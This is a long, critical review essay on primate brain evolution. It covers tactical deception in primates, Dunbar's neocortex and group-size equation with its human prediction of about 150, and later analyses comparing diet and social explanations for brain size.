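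Byrne and Corp studied 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. They measured how often free-ranging animals of each species used deception, counting every case that the original observer had judged to fit the definition. They then compared these rates with neocortex volume, the volume of the rest of the brain and group size, controlling for how much observers had studied each species. Neocortex volume predicted the rate of deception well, but the volume of the rest of the brain and group size had no significant effect. According to the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), this was the first evidence that a larger brain directly benefits social skill.

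Group size does not predict how much a species deceives, which is awkward for the social brain hypothesis because its supporters usually use group size to measure social complexity. If larger groups make harder social demands, and deception is a response to those demands, then species in larger groups should deceive more.

A defender could say that group size is too crude a measure, which may be true, but it also supplies the main evidence that social life enlarged primate brains, so it would be strange to dismiss it only here. A defender could also argue that large groups favour a large neocortex, which in turn makes deception possible. If group size affects deception only through the neocortex, an analysis that already includes neocortex size would show no further effect of group size. With only 18 species, the analysis could also miss a modest effect.

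The positive result could also arise because deception is simply one of the things that clever animals do. A later analysis of primate abilities found that rates of deception correlate with other measures of general intelligence. If the need to find fruit or termites had made a species clever, it might well use its cleverness to trick its neighbours too. Byrne and Corp read their result as consistent with social challenges having driven the growth of the neocortex, and the result supports little more than that.

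### How cooperation rewards cheats

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, asked why deception should be advantageous. In most theories of cooperation among unrelated animals, help depends on some condition, such as the other animal helping in return or having a good record. Those theories usually assume that cheats don't try to hide what they do.

In their model, individuals meet repeatedly in pairs. When one helps, it loses *c* and its partner gains a larger benefit *b*. There are three types.

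- *Conditional cooperators* help other cooperators and try to refuse everyone else, but they mistakenly help a known cheat in a proportion *s* of encounters.
- *Honest defectors* never help and do not hide it.
- *Tactical deceivers* never help either, but they pay a cost *d* to hide the fact, and the disguise works with probability *q*.

A cooperator helps a deceiver if the disguise works, or if it fails and the cooperator makes a mistake anyway. The probability of this is *m* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* = *q* + *s* − *qs*.

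McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. Suppose also that deceiving costs *d* = 0.2. In a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, the average payoffs per encounter are:

- a cooperator gets *b* − *c* = 1.0;
- an honest defector gets *sb* = 0.3, because the others usually recognise and refuse it;
- a deceiver gets *mb* − *d*, which is 1.06 if its disguise works 80% of the time (*m* = 0.84) and 0.7 if it works half the time (*m* = 0.6).

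Conditional cooperation therefore excludes open defectors but can let in good deceivers. The outcome then depends on whether cooperators get better at spotting the deceivers.

1. If the disguise always works 80% of the time, deceivers multiply until they have replaced the cooperators. There is then nobody left to exploit, and each deceiver gets −0.2 because it still pays for its disguise. Honest defectors, who get 0, take over, and both cooperation and deception disappear.
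2. If the disguise works only half the time, deceivers never get started.
3. If the disguise works less well as deceivers become more common, the two types can coexist. McNally and Jackson assume that *q* equals 1 minus the deceivers' share of the population, on the grounds that animals learn to spot a trick they meet often. With the numbers above, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both types average 0.56, and an honest defector would get only 0.20.

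Lasting deception thus depends on the assumption in the third case. When that assumption holds, cooperation and deception persist together. Deceivers need cooperators to exploit, and they do better than open cheats only because cooperators discriminate. Deception lowers the population's average payoff from 1.0 to 0.56.

The model also suggests how cooperation might drive something like Humphrey's ratchet, because cooperators would gain from seeing through disguises and deceivers would gain from improving them. But this extrapolates from the model, because no type in it becomes cleverer.

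### Do more cooperative species deceive more?

McNally and Jackson reasoned that each additional way of cooperating gives deceivers another opportunity, so species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more. They scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. For deception, they used Byrne and Whiten's records plus later published cases. Their regression corrected for shared ancestry and included the neocortex ratio and the number of papers on each species, as a measure of research effort.

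More cooperative species deceived more. Among free-ranging animals, each extra point of cooperation raised the logarithm of (deception frequency + 1) by 0.96 (standard error 0.34, *p* = 0.010). If the logarithms are natural, that multiplies (deception frequency + 1) by about 2.6. Adding captive animals reduced the estimate to 0.72, which was still significant. The neocortex ratio had no significant effect in either analysis, and neither did neocortex volume when used instead.

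This does not overturn Byrne and Corp's finding. The estimate for the neocortex ratio among free-ranging animals was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The two studies also use mostly the same deception records, so they could share errors.

The model describes animals that withdraw help from cheats, which the cooperation score captures only partly. A species gets a point for shared care of the young whether or not its members refuse to help those who do not contribute, and many helpers are relatives, who have a stake in the young anyway. Whiten and Byrne had suggested the opposite connection, that cooperation can make deception less useful. They had no records of deception from marmosets, tamarins or gibbons, and they proposed that these animals rarely benefit from deceit because they live in highly cooperative family groups. Both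 ideas could be true if cooperation rewards deception only between partners whose interests differ, but a score that adds up cooperative habits cannot test that.

### How much can anecdotes show?

The catalogue's evidence is anecdotal. The psychologist Irwin Bernstein, one of the critics whose replies appeared with the 1988 article, objected, 'The plural of "anecdote" is not "data."' He compared the questionnaire to asking people for dreams that came true, which would bring plenty of replies but no measure of how often people dream of accidents that never happen. Another critic, Roger Thomas, pointed out that a baboon that stares at the horizon while another is chasing it may really have seen something, or thought it had.

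Whiten and Byrne accepted much of this. They agreed that no single observation can establish that a species deceives intentionally, and they asked observers to record how often an animal performs the same act when it has nothing to gain. In one of their cases, a gorilla built six nests in about 40 minutes, each a little nearer to an infant she had been gazing at, but perhaps she usually built that many. If a baboon grooms a particular male's chin in only one minute out of every thousand, though, her doing so just before snatching his meat is unlikely to be chance. They also replied that repeated reports of the same trick from independent observers are stronger evidence than one good story, and that their informants knew the animals' normal behaviour well.

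The most worrying bias in comparisons between species is observers' expectations, which correcting for observation effort does not remove. Someone who thinks chimpanzees are brilliant may record a scheme where someone who has watched lemurs for the same number of hours records a coincidence. Whiten and Byrne themselves wondered whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who are keen to find cleverness. If observers expect more of large-brained species, recorded deception will correlate with neocortex size even if all species deceive equally often. McNally and Jackson are also cautious, calling their comparison initial support and not "an authoritative test".

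Experiments avoid some of these problems but are rare. Akst (2009), in *Can monkeys mislead*, reports one on capuchins, which give false predator alarms at food. Higher-ranking monkeys flee, leaving more for the caller. The experiment makes it much harder to argue that observers imagined the behaviour, though it leaves open what the caller understands.

### Mind-reading or fast learning

PA could have worked out that the adult male, who had not seen what happened, would believe that the female had attacked PA. That would require theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, know, believe or want. Whiten and Byrne saw a hint of this ability in their records, because in all three cases PA screamed only when helpers were nearby but out of sight.

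John Baldwin, another of the 1988 critics, offered a simpler explanation, that an animal deceives a companion by accident, gets a reward and does it again. PA might once have screamed in real fright near a feeding adult and found himself alone with the food. He could also have learned when to scream, because a male who can see that nobody has touched PA has no reason to come running, so screams in plain view would go unrewarded.

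The hamadryas female behind her rock is a harder case. Her leader could see her tail, back and the top of her head, but not her hands grooming the young male, so she can't have been following a rule such as "move until I can't see him". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied that she might still need only a physical notion of line of sight, much as a hunting animal stays downwind of its prey without thinking about what the prey can smell.

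Perhaps the best candidate for mind-reading came from Gombe. A chimpanzee was alone at a metal feeding box when it opened. When another chimpanzee appeared, the first quickly closed the box, walked off and sat down as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, hid behind a tree and watched until the first returned to the box, then took the bananas. Bernstein asked why the newcomer didn't push the other aside at the start. The researchers kept the boxes shut when two animals were present, so he could get bananas only by making the other think he had gone. But every record of this kind came from captive or artificially fed chimpanzees, and contributors could say almost nothing about how the animals had acquired their tricks.

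The argument continued for years. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, held that an animal with a theory of mind must have concepts such as "believe", "know", "want" and "see". A reply, *So much easier to attack straw men* (1998), accused her of misrepresenting published work and argued that informed observation can supply evidence as well as experiments can. Some experiments on monkeys supported the sceptics. Vonk (2020) cites Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth's finding that monkey mothers did not selectively warn offspring that were unaware of a danger.

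Byrne now thinks that animals learned most of the recorded tricks from natural coincidences. This still takes a good deal of intelligence, because the animal must know who is related to whom, who outranks whom and who has helped whom, and must learn a new tactic after very few trials. On this view, a larger neocortex would allow faster learning about companions, which would explain Byrne and Corp's result without mind-reading.

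### Byrne's alternative for the apes

Since then, researchers have accepted evidence of some theory of mind in all the great apes and in some crows and parrots. Byrne adds toothed whales and elephants as possibilities. He concludes that the Machiavellian hypothesis fails to predict this list, at least if group size measures social complexity. Several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape, and most birds form no lasting group larger than a pair.

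Some researchers have tried to defend the hypothesis by arguing that societies whose members split up and rejoin, such as those of chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins, may be harder to keep track of than their size suggests. But spider monkeys also live this way and have shown no sign of mind-reading, while gorillas live in cohesive groups and perform like other great apes. Byrne also objects that one could easily argue the opposite, since animals that are always together might gain most from understanding one another.

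In his view, apes differ from monkeys in technical skill. Apes can learn long sequences of actions with subroutines nested inside them, in which the two hands and even separate fingers do different jobs. He thinks they do this by parsing, which means breaking the actions they see another animal perform into parts and working out how the parts fit together. An ape that can parse food preparation can parse social behaviour too. It can learn which actions tend to follow which, and this may be enough to pass nonverbal theory-of-mind tests without adult humans' full understanding of beliefs.

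This reverses Humphrey's argument, because apes would owe part of their social understanding to the problem of getting food. Crows, which use tools and solve mechanical puzzles, give the idea some support. Still, Byrne has fitted his explanation to a list of species he already knew, which is the fault he finds with the rescue attempt. Capuchins use stone tools in the wild but are not on the list, so he would have to argue that their techniques are simpler than those of apes. His account also still requires companions, since an ape can learn a technique by parsing it only if it has another ape to watch.

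## Dunbar's comparison of neocortex size and group size

Byrne criticizes group size, the measure that Dunbar had made standard. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, Dunbar (1992) tested the social and ecological theories against each other by asking whether relative neocortex size correlates with group size or with how a species feeds and ranges.

Dunbar took brain volumes for 36 genera from measurements that Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981. A genus is a group of closely related species, such as the macaques. Dunbar treated each genus as one data point because genera usually represent separate evolutionary events. This reduces the problem of shared ancestry but doesn't remove it.

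Dunbar used four measures for the three ecological hypotheses: the percentage of fruit in the diet, the size of the home range adjusted for body weight, the distance travelled each day, and the type of extractive foraging. He classified extractive foraging with Kathleen Gibson's scheme, which sorts primates into four categories, because nobody had an objective measure of how much extraction a diet requires.

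Group size correlated with neocortex size, but none of the ecological measures did. The neocortex ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in mean group size. That figure slightly overstates the support for the hypothesis, because Dunbar chose the ratio for its good fit. In a later analysis of 24 monkey and ape species, including humans, Dunbar used independent contrasts, which correct for shared ancestry, and the ratio accounted for 40% of the variation (p = 0.001). The samples differ, so the correction does not explain all of the drop, but 40% is the safer figure.

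The test also puts ecological explanations at a disadvantage, because group size is a direct count of companions, while the percentage of fruit in the diet is a poor measure of how hard the fruit is to find. It also treats leaves as easy food, though Milton's howlers had to be choosy about them. Robert Barton and Andy Purvis found better evidence that the neocortex is linked specifically to group size. In their analysis, relative neocortex size correlated with group size but not with range area, and the hippocampus, a structure involved in spatial memory, showed the reverse.

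In 1995, Dunbar tested the relationship on species outside the original sample. He had no neocortex measurements for them, so he estimated each neocortex ratio from total brain size. The estimated ratios fitted the observed group sizes of 15 monkey species. The test covers new animals, but it can't separate the effect of the neocortex from that of the rest of the brain, because every neocortex figure was derived from total brain size. The 1995 paper also retested the extractive foraging hypothesis and again rejected it.

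Dunbar's third use of the results is more questionable. Some baboons live in layered societies, where small units form bands and bands form larger herds. He used the relationship between neocortex size and group size to work out which layer was the "cognitive" group. That is reasonable if the relationship is already well established, but a layer chosen because it fits the relationship can't also be evidence for it.

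### What the neocortex is supposed to limit

Dunbar proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can keep track of at once. A group that grows past this limit becomes unstable and starts to break up. A species can therefore move into a habitat that requires larger groups, such as one with more predators, only if it evolves a larger neocortex.

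Dunbar's claim that neocortex size limits group size seems to be about the largest group a species can sustain, but his data are average group sizes. *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (Dunbar, 1993) defends this choice by comparing primates with birds. Birds can leave a flock one at a time, but a primate group can split only once it is big enough to form two groups that can each survive. Primate groups therefore vary widely around their best size, and the largest ones on record were about to collapse. Dunbar concludes that the average estimates the limit better than the maximum does. The argument is plausible, but it implies that many groups of every species are above their supposed limit at any given time.

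Dunbar considers five abilities that might limit group size: recognising others by sight, remembering faces, remembering who has a relationship with whom, reading emotions, and manipulating information about relationships. He chooses the last by eliminating the others. Visual processing seems unlikely to be the limit because the visual part of the neocortex predicts group size less well (r² = 0.31) than the rest of the neocortex (0.61). Emotional centres such as the amygdala don't correlate with group size. Memory for faces seems unlikely because people can put names to about 2,000 faces but have a group size of only about 150. That last argument assumes the figure of 150, which comes from the same theory.

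Dunbar also reports that high-ranking males have less of a mating advantage in species with more neocortex, as the social hypothesis predicts if low-ranking males can get round them with alliances and female friends. Species with more neocortex also have longer childhoods, though not longer pregnancies, which suggests that a large neocortex needs years of learning. But young apes spend those years learning how to feed as well as how to behave, so long childhoods fit Humphrey's "school" and the ecological accounts about equally well.

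### How grooming holds a group together

A monkey in a group of 50 has only a few companions that it grooms regularly and that back it in disputes. Dunbar explains these bonds as protection against the stress of living together, which grows with the number of animals. These allies deter others from harassing the monkey without driving them away, so the group survives, along with whatever protection from predators it provides.

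If that is right, the brain should limit the size of these coalitions. The 1992 paper had already suggested that the overload happens inside grooming cliques, not across all the pairs in the group. In *Neocortex size and social network size in primates*, Kudo and Dunbar (2001) tested whether grooming cliques were larger in species with relatively more neocortex and in species with larger groups, as predicted, and found that they were in both cases. Many large groups also seemed to consist of smaller female subgroups linked by individual males.

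A monkey in a large group may be closely involved with only a few others, so it doesn't have to deal with all 1,225 relationships in a group of 50. Its social problem grows with the number of companions, but probably much more slowly than the number of pairs. The clique result is also not entirely secure. In *Social networks and social complexity in female-bonded primates*, Lehmann, Andrews and Dunbar analysed the grooming networks of female Old World monkeys. For a given group size, species with a higher neocortex ratio had smaller subgroups, or "clans", within the network, which they describe as contrary to expectation.

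Time is a separate limit. Across 22 species of Old World monkeys and apes that live in stable groups, Dunbar found that the share of the day spent grooming, G, rises with group size, N:

G = −0.772 + 0.287 × N

Baboons and macaques spend up to about 19% of their time grooming. Dunbar puts the ceiling at around 20%, which by his equation for grooming time and group size is enough for a group of about 72. A larger group would need a way to bond that takes less time.

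### Working out a number for humans

The equation that made Dunbar famous links mean group size N to the neocortex ratio CR across the 36 genera:

log₁₀(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(CR)

The human neocortex has a volume of about 1,006.5 cubic centimetres and the whole brain 1,251.8, so the rest of the brain is 245.3 and the ratio of neocortex to the rest is 4.1.

1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613.
2. Multiplying by 3.389 gives 2.077, and adding 0.093 gives 2.170.
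3. Ten to the power 2.170 is about 148.

Dunbar's 95% interval for human group size runs from 100 to 231. Predicted group size rises with more than the cube of the neocortex ratio, so a ratio of 2 gives a group of 13 and a ratio of 3 gives 51. If the human ratio were 10% higher, the predicted group would be 38% larger, so small differences in how anatomists measure a brain can change the prediction substantially.

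The human neocortex ratio also lies well beyond the range Dunbar used to fit the line. He acknowledges that statisticians frown on such extrapolation and calls the exercise exploratory. Other brain measures gave him predicted human group sizes of 108 (neocortex relative to body weight), 189 (an index of spare neurons) and 249 (absolute neocortex volume). The equation also does poorly for most of our closest relatives. It predicts groups of 62.5 for chimpanzees, against an observed average of 53.5, but Dunbar notes that no other non-human ape lives in groups of the predicted size. This makes the equation a weak basis for predicting human group size.

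He then looked for human groups of about 148. Societies of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers have several levels of grouping, and he asked whether any level was consistently that size, without trying to decide which level was the true one. Overnight camps averaged 38 people and tribes 1,155. Villages and clans fell between them, averaging 148.4 in the nine societies with accurate counts.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted interval is wide. If group size grew by the same multiple from camp to middle level and from middle level to tribe, the middle level would have about 209 people, which is also inside the interval. The sample is also small, at nine societies. Adding rougher figures for six more lowers the average to 135, and the four nomadic hunter-gatherer societies average 156.

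Dunbar also cites other groups of about 150 people. Hutterite farming communities in North America split when they reach about that size because peer pressure alone can't keep order in larger groups, and military companies usually have between 100 and 200 soldiers. His later review, *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, lists personal networks measured from Christmas cards, phone calls, wedding invitations and Facebook, with an average of about 154. But the averages of the individual studies range from 78 to 250, and much of this evidence would also fit a prediction of 100 or 200.

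Dunbar also uses the number to support a theory of language. By the grooming equation, people in groups of 148 would have to groom for 42% of the day, twice as much as any monkey does. He suggests that language evolved as a less time-consuming substitute, since a speaker can address several listeners at once and forage while talking. To get from chimpanzee groups of 53.5 to human groups of 147.8, talking would have to be 2.76 times as efficient as grooming, so a conversation should have one speaker and about 2.8 listeners. In a university refectory, he and a colleague counted an average of about 3.4 people in a conversation, against the predicted 3.8. The match is close, but people can't hear one another in much larger circles, which would keep conversations small whatever language evolved for.

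### The Stockholm re-analysis

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation with more species and with methods that account for shared ancestry. They used Bayesian models and generalised least squares, and described the brain in three ways.

| Brain measure | Species | Bayesian estimate (95% interval) | Least-squares estimate (95% interval) |
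|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, allowing for the rest of the brain | 71 | 69 (4–292) | 16 (2–128) |
| Neocortex divided by the rest of the brain | 71 | 109 (5–520) | 42 (5–336) |
| Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 80 (4–330) | 24 (3–176) |

The paper's abstract gives the intervals as 4 to 520 and 2 to 336, the extremes across all models of each type. Even the narrowest interval in the table is too wide to help anyone decide whether to limit an office to 150 people, as the Swedish tax authority did. Lindenfors and colleagues also point out that the estimates can't give an upper limit on human groups because they are averages.

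Part of the reason these intervals are so much wider than Dunbar's 100 to 231 is probably that they concern different things. An interval can estimate the average group size of primates with a ratio of 4.1, or the group size of a single species with that ratio. The second kind has to be much wider because primates with similar brains live in groups of very different sizes. It is the relevant one here because humans are a single species.

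Lindenfors and colleagues overreach when they call their result the last piece of evidence needed to disregard the number. Five of the six intervals in the table include 148. The primate data can neither confirm nor rule out a human group size of 150, so the case for it now depends on observations of human groups. Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number*, doubt that evidence about brains could settle the question. They argue that human groups depend on cultural tools such as kinship terms, which let people work out their relationship to others they hardly know.

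Dunbar, in *Dunbar's number*, an article for The Conversation, replied that the Stockholm group had made an elementary mistake by using least squares. On the same data, he says, least squares predicts 71 and his own method, reduced major axis regression, predicts 158. The difference between the two is simple. With *r* for the correlation between brain measure and group size, and *s* for the spread of each,

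- the least-squares slope is *r* × *s*(group) / *s*(brain);
- the reduced major axis slope is *s*(group) / *s*(brain).

The second formula leaves out the correlation, so its line is steeper than the least-squares line unless the fit is perfect. In 1993 the correlation was 0.87, and least squares would have given a slope of 2.96 instead of 3.39. Dunbar reported that year that the choice of line made little difference. It makes a large difference when the correlation is weaker, because the least-squares line flattens and the second formula's line does not.

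Dunbar is right that errors in measuring brains flatten a least-squares line, and that someone who wants the underlying relationship should correct for this. However, the reduced major axis line corrects as if brain size were as unreliable, relative to its spread, as group size is, and brain volumes are surely measured better than that. Dunbar recommends this steeper line "especially when we want to make predictions", but prediction is the use it suits least, because the least-squares line makes prediction errors smallest and is the standard choice for predicting one quantity from another.

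In The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, the Stockholm researchers applied Dunbar's method to their own data and got a group size of 290, with an interval of 226 to 372. Using only monkeys and apes, they got 404. It isn't clear why Dunbar got 158, but the two sides may have used different species or brain measures.

### From one line to four

Dunbar also replied that primates fall on four lines, not one, and that using the wrong line puts the prediction off "by a very long way".

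In 1992 Dunbar drew one line through all the genera. By 1998 he drew three roughly parallel lines, for apes, for monkeys and for prosimians, the group that includes lemurs and bushbabies. At the same group size, apes had a larger neocortex ratio than monkeys, and monkeys had a larger one than prosimians. He took this to mean that apes need more computing power to manage the same number of relationships. This changed the hypothesis considerably, because the neocortex would then limit some combination of the number of relationships and their complexity, rather than the number alone, and nobody had measured complexity.

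In 2001, Kudo and Dunbar found "as many as four" such levels, or grades. *Primate social group sizes exhibit a regular scaling pattern with natural attractors* (Dunbar, Mac Carron and Shultz, 2018) reported that species' average group sizes cluster near 2.5, 5, 15, 30 and 50. *Social complexity and the fractal structure of group size* then argued, from five brain measures and four databases, that the relationship between group size and brain size consists of four narrow grades.

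The later grades no longer follow the family tree. A single grade may contain baboons, spider monkeys and chimpanzees, which Dunbar explains by how their groups stay together. According to *Structural and cognitive mechanisms of group cohesion in primates*, the main problems of group life are that the animals drift apart as some feed while others rest, and that living close together is stressful. Species in small groups stay together simply by paying attention to one another. Those in medium-sized groups spend a lot of time grooming, and those in large groups also need the mental skills to handle animals they rarely deal with directly. Dunbar calls the result "a series of glass ceilings on group size". A species' groups can't grow past a certain size until it evolves the next solution, which would explain why group sizes come in steps.

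The Stockholm researchers object that the clustering ignores evolutionary relationships and that every revision produces a new Dunbar's number. The first objection is fair only if the grades result from ancestry, which Dunbar denies. The second is harder to answer, because choosing a grade for humans requires knowing how human groups are bonded or how large they are, and the equation was supposed to predict their size.

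### Testing the four grades

Dunbar posted the latest version of the claim in November 2025, in the preprint *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*. It reuses Stephan's brain data, adds an orangutan from another source, and mostly includes one species per genus. The method has four steps.

1. Draw a line through neocortex volume and total brain volume. How far a species lies above or below that line is its relative neocortex size.
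2. Relate group size to relative neocortex size. Ordinary regression finds a weak but significant relationship (r² = 0.096, p = 0.039), which accounts for about 10% of the variation.
3. Replace the ordinary line with a reduced major axis line. The paper reports a "marked improvement", to r² = 0.749.
4. Measure each species' distance from the new line and let a clustering program sort the distances into groups. Dunbar chose four clusters.

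The third step can't be right as it stands. In this setting r² is the square of the correlation, which depends only on the data, so drawing a different line through the same points leaves the correlation at 0.309 and r² at 0.096. If r² instead means the share of the variation in group size that the line accounts for, ordinary regression already gives the highest possible value, and any other line must do worse. For a reduced major axis line that share equals 2*r* − 1, which here is −0.38, so the line predicts group size less accurately than guessing the average for every species would.

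The paper doesn't explain how it reached 0.749. The figure may be the share of the points' total variance that lies along the line. With both variables on the same scale, that share is (1 + *r*)/2, which would be 0.65 here and 0.5 if the variables were uncorrelated. Because a figure of this kind is always at least 0.5, it can't be compared with 0.096.

The four clusters have average group sizes of 34.9, 17.4, 9.0 and 3.2, and a test of the differences between them gives F = 51.77, with a very small p-value. F compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. But a species' distance from the line depends directly on its group size. Species with large groups for their brains lie above the line and those with small groups lie below it, so the program was sorting species partly by group size, and the clusters were almost certain to differ in group size.

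The test can give a large F even when the data have no clusters. For example, cutting 46 numbers (as many as the test implies) from a single smooth bell curve into the four tightest clusters accounts for about 88% of their variation and gives an F of about 105. Dunbar's program clustered distances from a line rather than the group sizes, which weakens the effect by an amount that depends on the line's slope. But the standard p-value still has no clear meaning here, because it assumes that the clusters were fixed in advance. A fair test would run the whole procedure many times on simulated species without grades and count how often it separated them this sharply.

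Using several brain databases, as the earlier paper did, doesn't solve this if the clusters still depend on group size. Better evidence would be something that wasn't used to sort the species. Dunbar points to social habits, and the lowest cluster does consist mostly of species that live in pairs or forage alone, but such species have small groups by definition. A count of how often animals intervene in each other's fights would be more informative, if the clusters predicted it better than group size alone does.

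Some of the placements are also awkward. Chimpanzee communities tend to have either about 32 or about 59 members, so Dunbar entered the chimpanzee twice. The two points lie close to the lines for different grades, although the brain is the same. In three cases, species of the same genus also fall on different grades. Dunbar takes this as a sign that species change grade quickly when they enter new habitats, but it could also result from drawing boundaries through continuous data. He counts the sleeping band as the group for the talapoin, a small African monkey, and the resident community for the largely solitary orangutans.

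The first step also has a problem. It uses volumes in cubic centimetres, and its equation, neocortex = −2.516 + 0.735 × brain, predicts a negative neocortex volume for any brain smaller than about 3.4 cubic centimetres, which includes those of the smallest primates. Any neocortex then counts as larger than expected, so some tiny, solitary primates appear to have relatively large ones. Taking logarithms first, as Dunbar did in 1993, avoids this.

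The same paper also reports regressions that do use logarithms, and they support Dunbar better than the clusters do. Neocortex volume alone accounts for 49% of the variation in group size, compared with 47% for the whole brain and 40% for the parts outside the neocortex. Neocortex and whole-brain volume together account for 58%, and for a given brain size, species with more neocortex live in larger groups (p = 0.002). None of these regressions corrects for shared ancestry, a correction he considers unnecessary here. The neocortex's advantage over the whole brain also rests on very small differences, since the two volumes are almost perfectly correlated.

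## Diet against social life: the re-analyses since 2017

Dunbar's 1992 comparison linked neocortex size to group size and found no link with diet, but it covered only 36 genera. By 2017 researchers had brain sizes for well over a hundred species and could compare several explanations in one regression. Most of them switched from neocortex size to whole-brain size because it had been measured in far more species. They usually use endocranial volume, the space inside the skull, which anatomists measure by filling the skull with beads.

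### Two re-analyses from 2017

DeCasien began one of these studies as a doctoral student at New York University, after noticing a contradiction in the literature. As she describes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, one earlier study had found the largest brains, relative to body size, in monogamous species, while another had found them in species with polygynandry, where several males and several females live together and mate with one another. Both sets of researchers were able to claim support for the social brain hypothesis because it does not specify which mating system is hardest to live in.

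DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species. That was over three times as many as in previous studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). They classified diets as leaves, fruit, a mix of the two, or omnivorous, which adds animal protein, and recorded each species' group size, social system and mating system. After controlling for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters and that none of the social measures predicted brain size.

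DeCasien explains the effect of fruit with two of the older ecological ideas. Living on fruit may take more thought than living on leaves, and fruit may supply the energy for a larger brain. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for the social brain hypothesis. Foraging could replace social life as the reason for intelligence if fruit is hard to find, but if fruit only supplies energy, why larger brains evolved is still an open question.

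Later that year, Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, ran the same analysis on two data sets, each with roughly 100 species. Isler had compiled one from the literature, and two other researchers had compiled the other. The two sets had identical brain sizes and differed only in their information about behaviour and ecology. Besides body size, they used five predictors: group size, home range, whether a species is active by day, whether it lives on the ground, and whether it mainly eats leaves.

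Home range predicted brain size in both data sets, and daytime activity did in one. Neither group size nor leaf-eating was significant in either. When the analysis averaged over 1,000 possible family trees, the coefficients imply that day-active species had brains about 36% larger than nocturnal species of the same weight. A tenfold larger home range went with a brain 6% larger in one data set and 10% larger in the other. All five predictors together accounted for only two or three percentage points more of the variation in brain size than body size alone, which accounted for 77% in one data set and 73% in the other.

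### Species that are still adapting

Grabowski and colleagues objected to the statistics in both studies. The standard correction for ancestry implies that a species adapts instantly to a new way of life. If one lineage switched from fruit to leaves a million years ago and another did so 20 million years ago, it treats both as fully adapted leaf eaters, although the first may still have a brain close in size to its ancestors'.

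Their alternative gives each way of life its own best brain size, θ, and lets the brain approach it gradually. Leaving out the effect of body size, the change in log brain size *y* over a short time is

d*y* = −α(*y* − θ) d*t* + random change.

The larger α is, the faster the brain adapts. The half-life, the time it takes to cover half the remaining distance, is ln(2)/α. If it were 5 million years, the lineage that switched a million years ago would have covered 13% of the distance to the leaf eaters' best size, and the one that switched 20 million years ago 94%.

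They applied this to 128 species. The best model included mating system, group size and whether the species is a specialised leaf eater. It explained 87% of the variation in brain size, compared with 80% for body size alone, so it accounted for about a third of what body size had left unexplained. The estimated half-life was about 190 million years, 2.6 times the age of the primate tree, so the researchers couldn't estimate a best size for each way of life. They instead estimated trends, meaning how fast brains grow or shrink while a lineage keeps the same diet and mating system.

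Leaf-eating was associated with a downward trend in brain size. Among polygynandrous species, the model predicts that over the 73 million years of the tree, a lineage that always ate leaves would end up with a brain about half the size of one that never did. However, the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect (a difference of −0.67 in log brain size, with a standard error of 0.54). The evidence for diet is stronger when monkeys and apes are analysed alone, because the differences between leaf eaters and other species are much larger relative to their standard errors.

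The social effect is larger. Among species that do not specialise in leaves, the model predicts a threefold difference in brain size over the same period between polygynandry and spatial polygyny, in which females live apart and one male's range overlaps several of theirs. But the main change from one system to the other coincides with a single jump in brain size near the origin of monkeys and apes, and the largest drop coincides with the marmoset family's move to polyandry, where one female mates with several males. The regression therefore depends on two old events, which is the weakness that Felsenstein's method was meant to expose.

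Grabowski and colleagues tested for this. A model with only the two jumps fitted worse than the one with diet and mating system. Mating system also stayed in the best model when they analysed only monkeys and apes, which diversified after the earlier jump. This second test still includes marmosets, so it addresses only half of the concern.

Group size had a slightly negative effect on brain size, mostly because of the lemurs and their relatives. Doubling it went with a brain 2.7% smaller over the whole span of the tree. Sociality in the paper's title therefore refers to mating systems, and group size, on which Dunbar built his case, had the opposite effect to the one he proposed.

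### Looking inside the brain

In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) analysed the whole brain, the neocortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. For 83 primates with complete records, they used two social measures: group size and a four-step scale of social cohesion, from solitary species to ones that always live in groups. Diet, recorded either as a type or as the number of kinds of food a species eats, appeared in all the best models. Both social measures were also linked to whole-brain size. Among 85 carnivores, however, they found no support for the social brain hypothesis, and home range was the most notable predictor.

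In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues examined two smaller parts of the brain. The frontal pole, at the front of the brain, supports metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex supports working memory. The researchers expected the frontal pole to matter both for foraging and for understanding companions, and the dorsolateral region to matter mainly for foraging. They measured both regions in 31 brains from 16 species, including humans, and compared the measurements with 11 social and ecological variables.

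For both regions and for the whole brain, the best model combined body mass, daily travel distance and population density. Travel distance was a proxy for the difficulty of foraging, and population density for the difficulty of social life. The coefficients below are standardised, so they can be compared within each row.

| Brain measure | Daily travel distance | Population density |
|---|---|---|
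| Whole brain | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Frontal pole | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.35 | 0.30 (p = 0.067) |

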